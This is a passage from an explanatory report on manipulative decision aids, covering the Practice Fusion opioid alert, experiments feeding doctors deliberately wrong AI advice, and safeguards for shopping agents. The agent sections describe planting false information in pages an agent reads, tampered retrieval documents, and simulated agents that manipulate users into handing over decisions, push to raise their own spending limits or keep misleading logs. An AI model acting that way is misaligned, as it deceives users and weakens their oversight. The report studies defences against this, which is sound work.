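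The emails quoted in the document leave little doubt that the alert was meant to increase the drug maker's opioid sales. Doctors had become wary of high doses, and the average dose of the company's leading opioid was falling. Practice Fusion offered to target patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for the drug maker. One employee estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue, and told colleagues to leave the estimate out of the written proposal and explain it in person. The companies had also discussed using the software to check patients for a history of substance abuse, but dropped the idea.

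The drug maker's marketing staff helped design the alert. They asked for extended-release opioids to appear as a treatment option, and Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing these drugs, approved the change. In the same month as the contract, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline recommending other treatments over opioids for chronic pain. The CDC advised doctors who did start a patient on opioids to begin with the immediate-release kind. People at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert but left out its recommendations.

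The alert went live in July 2016 and followed fixed rules:

1. A message encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, another message suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire, a last message called for a treatment plan and offered a menu of options.

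The menu had nine entries in alphabetical order, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and "opioid therapy", with the extended-release kind mentioned in brackets. The opioid entry appeared even if the patient's pain was not severe or the patient had never taken an opioid.

The alerts appeared about 230 million times before they stopped in spring 2019. In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the case was the first criminal action against a maker of health-record software. About $26 million of the total was a fine and forfeiture for the opioid scheme, the only conduct Practice Fusion admitted. The rest settled civil claims, some of which concerned thirteen other alerts for drug companies and false statements made to get the software certified. The company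 also had to get an independent organisation's approval for any sponsored alert before doctors saw it.

Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to conspiring with Practice Fusion, among other crimes. No drug company had previously been found guilty over its dealings with a health-records company, according to the Department of Justice. In April 2026 a judge sentenced Purdue to about $5.5 billion in penalties, but KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026) reports that most of this will go unpaid. The government will collect $225 million if Purdue uses its remaining assets to repay creditors, mainly the state and local governments that bore the costs of the opioid crisis. Fox Business' *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case* (2026) reports that Purdue announced it would close on May 1 and transfer its assets to a new company, Knoa Pharma.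 Prosecutors charged the company but no employees or owners, according to AM 920 The Answer's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*.

### How many extra prescriptions

Doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. But the alerts appeared most often to doctors whose patients were in pain, so this difference alone doesn't show that the alerts changed prescribing. *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) makes a better comparison, using data from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. It follows 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion before the alert existed and compares them with doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other software. The table shows how many Medicare claims for long-acting (extended-release) opioids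 the average doctor generated in a year.

| Doctors | 2013–2015, before the alert | 2016–2018, alert active | 2019–2021, alert removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Users of other software | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as opioid rules tightened, but it fell less among Practice Fusion's users. Their average dropped by 2.5 claims while the alert was active, compared with 3.6 for the other doctors, a gap of 1.1. After adjusting for differences between patients, doctors and areas, Li and Zhou estimated that the alert added about 0.8 claims per doctor per year, or 5.9%. Claims for short-acting opioids, which the alert was not meant to promote, did not change significantly.

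Across the 5,401 doctors, the 5.9% effect comes to roughly 4,300 extra claims a year for a highly addictive drug, even though it looks small beside the effect of the chatbot that moved about 41 in every 100 readers towards a sponsored book. The true number of extra claims was probably much higher, because the alert had already reached 97,000 healthcare providers by the end of November 2016 and many of their patients were not on Medicare.

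The gap widened to 11.6% after the alert disappeared. Li and Zhou attribute this to a habit the doctors had formed. They found a similar gap among doctors who had moved to a new city, so existing patients asking for more of the same drug can't fully explain it.

Another possibility is that Practice Fusion's users were slower to cut back on opioids for reasons unrelated to the alert. The two groups followed similar trends before 2016, but the data cover only three years of that period. If the trends could have diverged after 2016 as much as they did between earlier years, the effect is significant only at the weaker 10% level. The evidence that the alert raised prescribing is good but not conclusive, and the evidence on habit is weaker.

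The harm to patients is harder to measure. Areas with more Practice Fusion users had more Medicare patients in opioid addiction treatment programmes in 2020 and 2021. But Medicare did not cover these programmes before 2020, so nobody can check whether those areas already had more addiction before the alert.

### Why trained doctors did not notice

The alert looked like ordinary medical guidance. It named no brand, and the contract cited an official quality measure under which doctors make a plan for patients in pain. Most of the treatments on the menu came from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The companies added opioids to that list, although the article identified extended-release opioids as a risk factor for overdose and addiction. A doctor would have had trouble finding out that a marketing department had helped write the menu.

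It also appeared when the doctor already had the patient's record open, and one click created a treatment plan. The early messages helped bring up the menu, since a doctor who agreed to record pain scores could trigger the later alerts.

No single prescription had to look wrong, because opioids are a reasonable treatment for some people with severe pain. The steering was visible only in totals that an individual doctor never saw. The alert appeared during 21 million visits in its first five months, an average of more than 200 for each provider it reached. Li and Zhou estimate that a typical doctor in their sample wrote less than one extra Medicare prescription a year for these drugs, too few for anyone to notice by thinking back over their own patients.

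The two companies did look at totals at a meeting in December 2016, where Practice Fusion showed the drug maker charts of a general shift towards extended-release opioids. It also reported that pain scores had fallen for only 39% of patients on these drugs, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. This may partly be because patients with the most stubborn pain received the strongest drugs. One of the drug maker's lawyers had reservations and considered pausing the programme. Practice Fusion then supplied material for legal review that did not explain the commercial aim. The programme continued for more than two years.

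The alert was manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition, and it was much simpler than the chatbots in the book and index-fund experiments. Practice Fusion's software applied a few fixed thresholds and displayed a list. It worked by directing attention to pain and making one treatment easy to choose, so a manipulative aid can do serious damage without fluent conversation.

Doctors could have checked the alert against the public CDC guideline, which advised against starting a new patient on an extended-release opioid. State limits on opioid prescriptions did not reduce the alert's effect. Li and Zhou suggest that these limits left doctors to judge what was medically necessary, and the alert influenced that judgement. The lasting effect was smaller in states where more people searched online for Practice Fusion after the settlement. Perhaps doctors who learned of the scheme corrected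 their habits, although online searches are a crude measure of what doctors knew.

### Deliberate errors in AI advice

Unlike the Practice Fusion data, experiments can show how an individual doctor responds to a particular piece of wrong advice, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first 10 correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

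Radiologists with little experience put 79.7% of mammograms in the right category when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but warns against applying the numbers directly to practice because the AI was simulated. Each group's drop in accuracy also reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

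Newer trials have used language models, which give reasons as well as an answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. One group could see the original advice, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

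Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That figure is an average over all six cases, but the flawed group received wrong advice on only three. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the flawed group scored about 28 points lower on the three with wrong advice. Its doctors' leading diagnosis was also right less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

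The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Another experiment compared the performance of 223 healthcare professionals with and without AI advice. According to the summary in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), correct advice made a right decision about ten times as likely (presumably an odds ratio), while wrong advice lowered accuracy well below what the professionals achieved without help.

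Doctors still needed help with wrong advice from a newer model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups received the flawed advice, so this difference measures the benefit of the warnings, not the harm done by the errors. The warnings relied on independent models, which a company that wanted to steer doctors would have no reason to supply.

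### Experience as a defence

Dratsch's very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the beginners, but were still wrong more than half the time. Experience looked far more protective in a simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty trainee radiologists read reports on 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later. Ten trainees were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

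| Study and group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the AI estimated a low risk of cancer for a case that was cancer, early trainees chose the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right. Advanced trainees chose correctly about as often either way. They also recognised the bad estimates, since their median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 to 1, while early trainees' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

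Differences between the tasks probably explain much of why the trainees seemed harder to mislead than very experienced radiologists. Dratsch's participants had to interpret an image, while the trainees read a written description of what the scan showed. The wrong estimates were also at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, so someone who knew what the description implied could soon see that the number did not fit. Expertise seems to help most when it lets a person check the advice quickly, much as a highlighted path helped people spot a wrong exit from a maze. The exact figures are weak evidence because each group had only ten people.

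Across a wider range of studies, the benefit of experience is uncertain. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found 11 studies that tested whether expertise changed how clinicians used AI advice. In four, experts followed the advice less often than novices did, and in the other seven there was no clear link.

Familiarity with a particular drug may have made doctors less susceptible to the alert. Li and Zhou estimate that the alert raised long-acting opioid claims by about 18% among doctors who had none in 2015, and had no effect on doctors who had about three. The companies had targeted patients who were new to opioids, and doctors who were new to these drugs may also have been easier to influence. But the reported analysis does not seem to account for whether heavier prescribers everywhere were cutting back more, which would make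 experience look more protective than it was.

Experience would also protect doctors less against a paid alert than against a planted error. The advanced trainees saw risk estimates that were plainly wrong for the case in front of them. The pain alert listed a treatment that was sometimes right alongside eight others, so an expert who judged each patient separately might have found nothing to object to.

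### The cost of rejecting good advice

A doctor who distrusted every recommendation would be safe from manipulation but would make other mistakes. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. The AI's answer differed from the clinician's first answer in only 13 of those 46 cases. In the other 33, the clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis that matched the AI's.

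When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians accepted its diagnosis 79% of the time. Their final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they accepted it and 32% of those where they rejected it. Professors of ear medicine rejected it more often than trainees did, but their final diagnosis was right in 11 of the 26 cases they rejected. Their greater scepticism was therefore a poor indicator of when the AI was wrong, although 26 cases are too few to say much about professors in general.

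Less experienced doctors often have the most to gain from AI support. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), language-model support raised the share of correct treatment decisions for stroke patients from 60% to 85% among non-specialists, and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Non-specialists and junior trainees are also more likely to agree with wrong AI advice, but a rule barring them from using AI would deprive them of a great deal of good advice as well as protecting them from bad advice.

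Doctors can also fail to use a capable aid. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors scored 76% on written cases with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Doctors who had the model may have ignored its good answers or asked it poor questions. The model is now old.

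A trial in real clinics offers some reassurance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports that researchers looked for signs that doctors had simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. They could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. However, the chatbot was not designed to steer doctors, and such a comparison would probably not detect a shift as small as one extra prescription per doctor per year.

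Clinicians dismiss many of the alerts they see. A dermatologist who had used Practice Fusion for five years told the Los Angeles Times that she couldn't recall a pain alert of that kind. Ignoring alerts would have protected her patients from this one, but the same software also warned doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations.

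## Agents that choose and buy for the user

A doctor who disliked Practice Fusion's pain alert could close it and write a different prescription. Someone whose AI agent orders a suitcase can reject the choice before the purchase only if the agent asks first. Even then, the user may see only the chosen suitcase and its price, whereas readers in the book experiment could compare five titles.

A shop or an outsider can also target the agent itself, for example by planting false information in the product pages it reads.

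An agent brings the same tendencies to every order, whereas a person who chooses badly one day may choose well the next. A popular agent brings those tendencies to millions of households. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports a field study and an experiment in which agents built on language models moved people towards popular options and narrowed the range they explored. Personalisation may make this worse, since an agent that keeps picking the most likely option for a user gives them less and less variety. This bias arose without a sponsor, but a sponsor could exploit an agent's consistency across orders and households. If each year a million agents overpay by $2 on 100 orders each, their users lose $200 million a year.

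### What Dots and Muse ask before they buy

OpenAI introduced Dots in September 2026. A dot is a personal agent that has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working on the user's goals between conversations. Users choose what it may do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. They can also set custom rules, and a separate check runs before the dot acts, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

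In November OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay for purchases. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan, fingerprint or similar method (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, 2026). The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the dot nor the shop receives the real one. Wallet was first available to US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan. OpenAI extended it to US Plus subscribers on December 2 (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

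Meta launched a rival agent, Muse, on September 8. Meta says Muse asks permission before sensitive actions, such as sending mail or buying something, and keeps an audit trail, according to Gear Live (2026). A separate system, Sentinel, allows each action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse pays through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe. If a shop does not accept Link, Stripe issues a single-use card that works only for the approved purchase.

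These checks protect users from theft and unauthorised spending much better than from steering. A face scan confirms who approved an order, and a single-use card stops a shop from charging again. Neither would reveal that an equally good suitcase cost $60 less elsewhere. Wallet users keep their card's protections for disputes over things like defective goods, but these probably wouldn't cover a working suitcase that cost too much.

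According to Constantin, OpenAI is not taking a cut of purchases for now, which removes one obvious reason to favour expensive products. But the approval step may change, because OpenAI expects users will eventually leave purchases entirely to their agent, within limits on spending, categories or time periods.

Some companies refuse to deal with agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. An agent that can't use the cheapest shop may buy from another one. Nobody has manipulated the user, but a user who sees only the final order can't tell that the agent left out the cheapest offer.

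### False evidence and misleading presentation

An agent might be harder to fool than a person, since it can read more and doesn't get tired. *The Illusion of Choice*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives some support for this. It compared people with agents deciding on someone's behalf. Both relied on a system that searches documents and answers from what it finds. In one condition, the researchers tampered with the documents and the system's instructions. The decisions were artificial, so each had a known right answer. Manipulation reduced accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 for agents.

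Agents also corrected their initial decisions 93% of the time when new evidence arrived, compared with 40% for people. Only 60% of the people in the manipulated condition recognised the manipulation, even after a disclosure. However, agents reported manipulation where there was none 48% of the time, compared with 30% for people.

Another 2026 study, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, seems to contradict this. Manuel Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh tested 14 models on a game designed for people, and found that the models usually followed misleading cues more readily than people did. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. The player chooses among baskets of hidden prizes and can use points to reveal a prize before choosing. A good player reveals enough prizes to find a valuable basket without using too many points.

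The researchers then added nudges to the game. They preselected a basket, suggested one at random, or made some prizes cheaper to reveal.

| Nudge | How often people followed it | How often models followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected basket | 88% | 99% to 100% for several models |
| Random suggestion, early in the game | 35% | Much more often for many models |
| Random suggestion, late in the game | 25% | 7% to 13% for some models |
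| Highlighting that drew attention to worse choices | 57% | 83% to 100% for most models |

The highlighting result is the most worrying for shoppers, because most models followed the cue even when it was misleading. Models and people differed little on preselected baskets, which both rarely rejected. Some models responded less than people did to late suggestions, so the models were not more easily swayed in every case. An earlier version by Cherep and colleagues, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), called the models "hypersensitive" because people are sensitive to nudges too.

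Both findings can be right because the studies changed different things. In *The Illusion of Choice*, the information was false or slanted, so someone who weighed it carefully could still reach the wrong answer. Cherep and colleagues changed only how the game presented the prizes, not the prizes themselves. Models may be better than people at noticing inconsistencies in a set of documents but worse at ignoring an uninformative label.

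Both results might occur because agents respond strongly to whatever they have just received. They would then readily revise a decision when corrected and also follow a meaningless highlight. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit well with the finding that some models ignored late suggestions.

The figures also measure different things. A fall in accuracy depends on how accurate each group was without manipulation, while the nudge results count how often a player followed a cue. The first study therefore doesn't show that agents are about half as easy to manipulate as people.

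Real shops combine both kinds of influence. Fake reviews corrupt the evidence, while a "recommended" badge or a preselected delivery option changes the presentation. Cherep told Dolan that developers may be able to detect and remove deliberate attacks, but that nudges will always be part of the setting where agents make decisions. The game was far simpler than a shopping site, but the same team has since found that agents respond to nudges in realistic online shopping tasks. The models in the game ranged from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to its GPT-5 family. Dots run on a newer model, Astra (Voorhees, 2026, *OpenAI's Dots*), so the exact rates may not apply to them.

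Models that spent longer reasoning were better at resisting unhelpful nudges, but Cherep and colleagues estimated that running such agents could cost 30 to 100 times as much as running standard ones. If an ordinary decision costs 1 cent, a careful one would cost between 30 cents and $1. That is worth paying for a $900 laptop but hard to justify for a $4 bar of soap. The trade-off is similar to the one in the maze experiments, where people checked the AI's answer when the likely gain was worth the effort. A company that wants to save money would cut back on reasoning first for small purchases, which make up many of the purchases an agent handles.

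### Fake shops in chatbot answers

Before an agent can compare products, it has to find a genuine shop. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which a company called Podqi asked chatbots questions such as "What are the top websites for buying [brand]?" about roughly 151 brands. Perplexity included a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The risky sites impersonated real retailers, used the names of defunct ones or sold knock-offs.

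Across the three chatbots, 57% of the answers that included a risky site recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of such answers. The rates depend on which questions Podqi asked, since some, such as those about a brand's regional website, produced more risky sites than others.

Even the lowest of these rates becomes a problem with repeated use. If someone asked ten such questions and each answer carried the same independent risk, the chance of seeing at least one risky site would be about 34% with Gemini, 57% with ChatGPT and 80% with Perplexity.

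The test covered what chatbots tell shoppers and did not measure whether agents buy from these sites. A person might notice a strange address or a suspiciously low price, although some fakes are convincing. An agent that goes straight to checkout gives the person no chance to notice. Substitute card numbers can limit the loss, because a fake shop that receives a single-use number can take the price of one order but can't keep charging the account.

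### A worked example of an approval threshold

The simplest safeguard is to require approval for purchases above a certain price. Suppose a household's agent places 40 orders a month, of which 36 are small and average $20, and 4 are large and average $150. Sellers have learned to steer the agent, and a tenth of every bill is an overcharge. Without approvals, the household loses $72 a month on small orders and $60 on large ones.

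Now suppose the agent has to ask the user before buying anything over $50, and the user spots half of the overcharges and buys at a fair price instead. The table compares this rule with asking about every order. All the figures are invented.

| Rule | Requests a month | Overcharges spotted | Loss on small orders | Loss on large orders | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approvals | 0 | None | $72 | $60 | $132 |
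| Approval above $50 | 4 | Half of those on large orders | $72 | $30 | $102 |
| Approval for every order, read carefully | 40 | Half | $36 | $30 | $66 |
| Approval for every order, mostly unread | 40 | A tenth | $65 | $54 | $119 |

The $50 threshold prevents less than a quarter of the loss, because more than half of the money is spent on orders too small to trigger it. Asking the user to approve every order works better than the threshold if the user keeps reading the requests, but worse if the user gets so used to 40 requests a month, rather than four, that they tap "approve" without looking. A user who is asked about every order but spots fewer than about 23% of the overcharges would have been better off with the threshold.

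People may well fall below that point. Techlicious calls asking for approval before every sensitive action a weakness of autonomous agents, including Muse. A face scan takes about a second and confirms the user's identity even if they haven't read the order. After a few days of use, Voorhees found a dot's requests for app access natural rather than annoying, but approving the fortieth grocery order may feel different.

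Letting the agent ask the user only when something looks suspicious might reduce the number of requests, but only if its suspicions are accurate. An agent with the 48% false-alarm rate reported in *The Illusion of Choice* would interrupt nearly half of honest purchases, and users would soon learn to ignore it.

A manipulated agent could also easily get around a threshold by splitting each $150 order into four orders of $37.50, so the user would never receive a request. A monthly cap on unapproved spending would limit this. With a cap of $800, the usual $720 of small orders would go through, but splitting the large orders would bring the total to $1,320, so the agent would need approval once it reached the cap. The cap would not prevent steady overcharging, such as the $72 on small orders, because it is part of the household's normal spending.

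A price threshold also misses recurring charges that add up. A $15 monthly subscription falls under a $50 threshold even though it costs $180 a year. A better rule would count everything the user has to pay before they can cancel, or require approval for anything that renews.

### Irreversible steps, delay and undo

Some steps, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket, need approval at any price because they can't be undone. Fortune (2026) suggests that a bank transfer or the release of medical records could trigger a fresh confirmation. A price threshold would not flag the release of records, which costs nothing. Reserving approval for such steps also keeps requests few, so the user is more likely to read them.

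An agent could also wait before completing a purchase. If it holds non-urgent orders until the evening and sends them to the user in one list, the user has time to notice, for example, that the household already has three bottles of shampoo. The delay also makes false urgency less effective as a sales tactic. Waiting can be expensive when prices really are rising, as they may be for flights, so a user might prefer to exempt flights from the delay and approve each one immediately.

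Some protections let users undo a purchase after it is made. Link's protections for Muse cover lost and damaged items, fee-free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases, according to The Paypers. They also include price-drop adjustments, which could recover some overpayments. These protections can help users who were steered to a bad choice, because they don't have to prove wrongdoing. But users have to notice the bad choice first, and groceries may be gone before anyone checks the price. Even when users do notice, few will return soap over a $2 overcharge.

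### Logs, outside checks and the seller's agent

Users can't reverse choices they don't know about, so they need a log they can read. Wallet keeps a record of what the user approved, and dots have a list of recent activity. Such records would help a user whose agent bought the wrong item, but they would help less in a dispute about steering, since a record that the user approved an overpriced suitcase mostly supports the shop's case. A more useful log would also list the cheaper options the agent rejected, any shops it could not use, and its reasons. But a manipulated agent may write a misleading log, so its recommendations may also need an independent check.

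Another approach is to enforce the user's rules outside the agent. In the design Fortune describes, a digitally signed record holds the rule the user approved, and the retailer compares the purchase with it at checkout. A ban on buying would then stop a sale even if someone had persuaded the agent to go ahead. This should work well for rules such as "spend no more than $50" or "no subscriptions". It can't enforce "buy the best value", because the retailer can't check that and has little incentive to.

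Meta's Sentinel applies a similar idea within one product. It runs separately from Muse, so a shop that misleads Muse does not automatically control what leaves the system. But Meta built both, so Sentinel is weak protection if Muse steers users to serve Meta's own interests. Techlicious notes that US regulators fined Meta $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy settlement, in a case unrelated to Muse.

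The agent may also press for more control. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025) studies simulated assistants instructed to manipulate users into handing over decisions, and notes that research on delegation has mostly assumed a well-meaning AI. An agent that suggests raising its own spending limit after a month of good purchases may be offering a real convenience, but the user should be able to set that limit without the agent's advice, in settings the agent can't change.

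Shops are likely to have their own agents, and the user's agent should not share private information with them. If a shop's agent learns that a buyer will pay up to $200, it has no reason to offer the product for $140. The user's agent should also treat anything the shop's agent writes as a sales claim to check. This separation is harder to guarantee when one company runs both sides. OpenAI already sells advertising and invites businesses to upload product feeds and set up profiles in ChatGPT, while dots shop for users. Such a platform knows what buyers want and profits from sellers, so users have to trust it not to use what it knows about them to benefit sellers.

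## Tests of ways to protect the person being advised

Someone who can't tell what an agent's maker earns from sellers can still think harder about the advice, check it, or ask another person. Someone else can also test the aid before anyone uses it. Most experiments on these measures used advice that was wrong by mistake. A company that steers its users has a reason to get around safeguards, so a measure that catches honest errors may not stop manipulation. Two simple measures, "Sponsored" labels and payment for accuracy, have proved weak.

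### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts the habit of accepting the first answer. Examples from medicine include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

An influential test with AI predates today's chatbots. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it proposed replacing a low-carbohydrate ingredient instead of the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw the suggestion and a short explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves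 first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. It recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

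Forcing left overall accuracy unchanged, which suggests that people also rejected a few more good suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. On those rough figures, forcing raises accuracy only if more than about one suggestion in five is wrong. It could still be worthwhile with a more reliable aid if the errors it prevents do much more harm than the ones it causes.

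People found the forcing designs more complex, and they handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by user ratings would probably drop the safeguard. The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

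The AI's errors in this experiment were not meant to manipulate, and anyone who paused could see the overlooked rice or bread on the plate. Pausing helps less when a shopper's only information about five novels comes from a chatbot promoting one of them.

### Adapting the help to the person

Slowing everyone down wastes the time of people who would have checked the AI's advice anyway. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the people who need slowing down. Participants played a doctor with 20 minutes to treat as many sick aliens as possible. Each alien was a logic puzzle, and an AI often recommended a medicine. The researchers included probe questions on which they had the AI recommend the wrong medicine. In a first study of 147 people, two probes identified with 92% accuracy which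 participants were in the half that over-relied more.

A second study, with 526 people, used two probes and then adapted the help. If someone over-relied, the program hid the AI's recommendation whenever the AI was uncertain. These people were 3 percentage points more accurate than the AI, while over-reliers who always saw the recommendation first were 3 points less accurate than it. The more careful participants got a different version of the adapted help, which did not make them more accurate. They took about 51 seconds per puzzle, compared with 44 when they always saw the recommendation first. Across all participants, the adapted help did not significantly improve accuracy.

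The program assumed that the AI was uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong. A sponsored aid could report complete confidence in the sponsor's product, and the program would then show the recommendation to the people most likely to follow it. A seller could also misuse the probes to learn which customers accept bad advice, since two probes took about six minutes on average. A hospital could run the probes on its own staff and withhold the results from the company that supplies the aid.

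*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports less over-reliance when the AI system inserted forced pauses only at certain moments. Buçinca and Krzysztof Gajos used reinforcement learning, a method that improves by trial and error, to choose which kind of help to give. Harvard's engineering school reports that with many of the resulting strategies, people and AI together outperformed either alone. These systems were also meant to improve honest advice, but whoever sets the learning goal could choose sales instead of accuracy.

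### Checking tools

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent one prompt from a prepared list and received false information, in a style that was more conversational for some people than for others. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that one of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people normally think of machines as mechanical and lacking judgement, and a conversational style makes them less likely to think this.

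The researchers also gave people either no checking tool, a small warning icon, a button they had to click to check the claim, or a button they could ignore. The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it. People who choose to check may already be more suspicious, so the compulsory button gives better evidence that checking itself lowers trust.

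This comes closer to a test against manipulation than the ingredient experiment does, because the researchers planted the false claims and varied a style that made them more believable. But the checking tool was not set up to mislead. A company selling ginger capsules could leave the tool out, or link it to a flattering study of its own. The tool also catches only false claims, so the index-fund chatbot could still argue for the worse fund using only true statements about its fees.

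Most people can already check an AI's answers with a search engine. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

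Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool on every one of the six questions, and 63 did so on none. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no measurable effect on whether they checked it. People who generally trusted chatbots were the most likely to accept a bad answer and, because they checked less, the least likely to discover that it was wrong.

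Opening more of these ordinary web pages did not predict better answers. One likely reason is that the researchers chose each wrong answer because it was the most common misleading one in search results, so someone who searched could easily find the chatbot's mistake repeated elsewhere. A seller could create the same situation by filling the web with pages that support its claims.

People who tended to consult a second AI were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted it more than they usually did. Their higher accuracy may therefore have come more from their habits than from the second AI.

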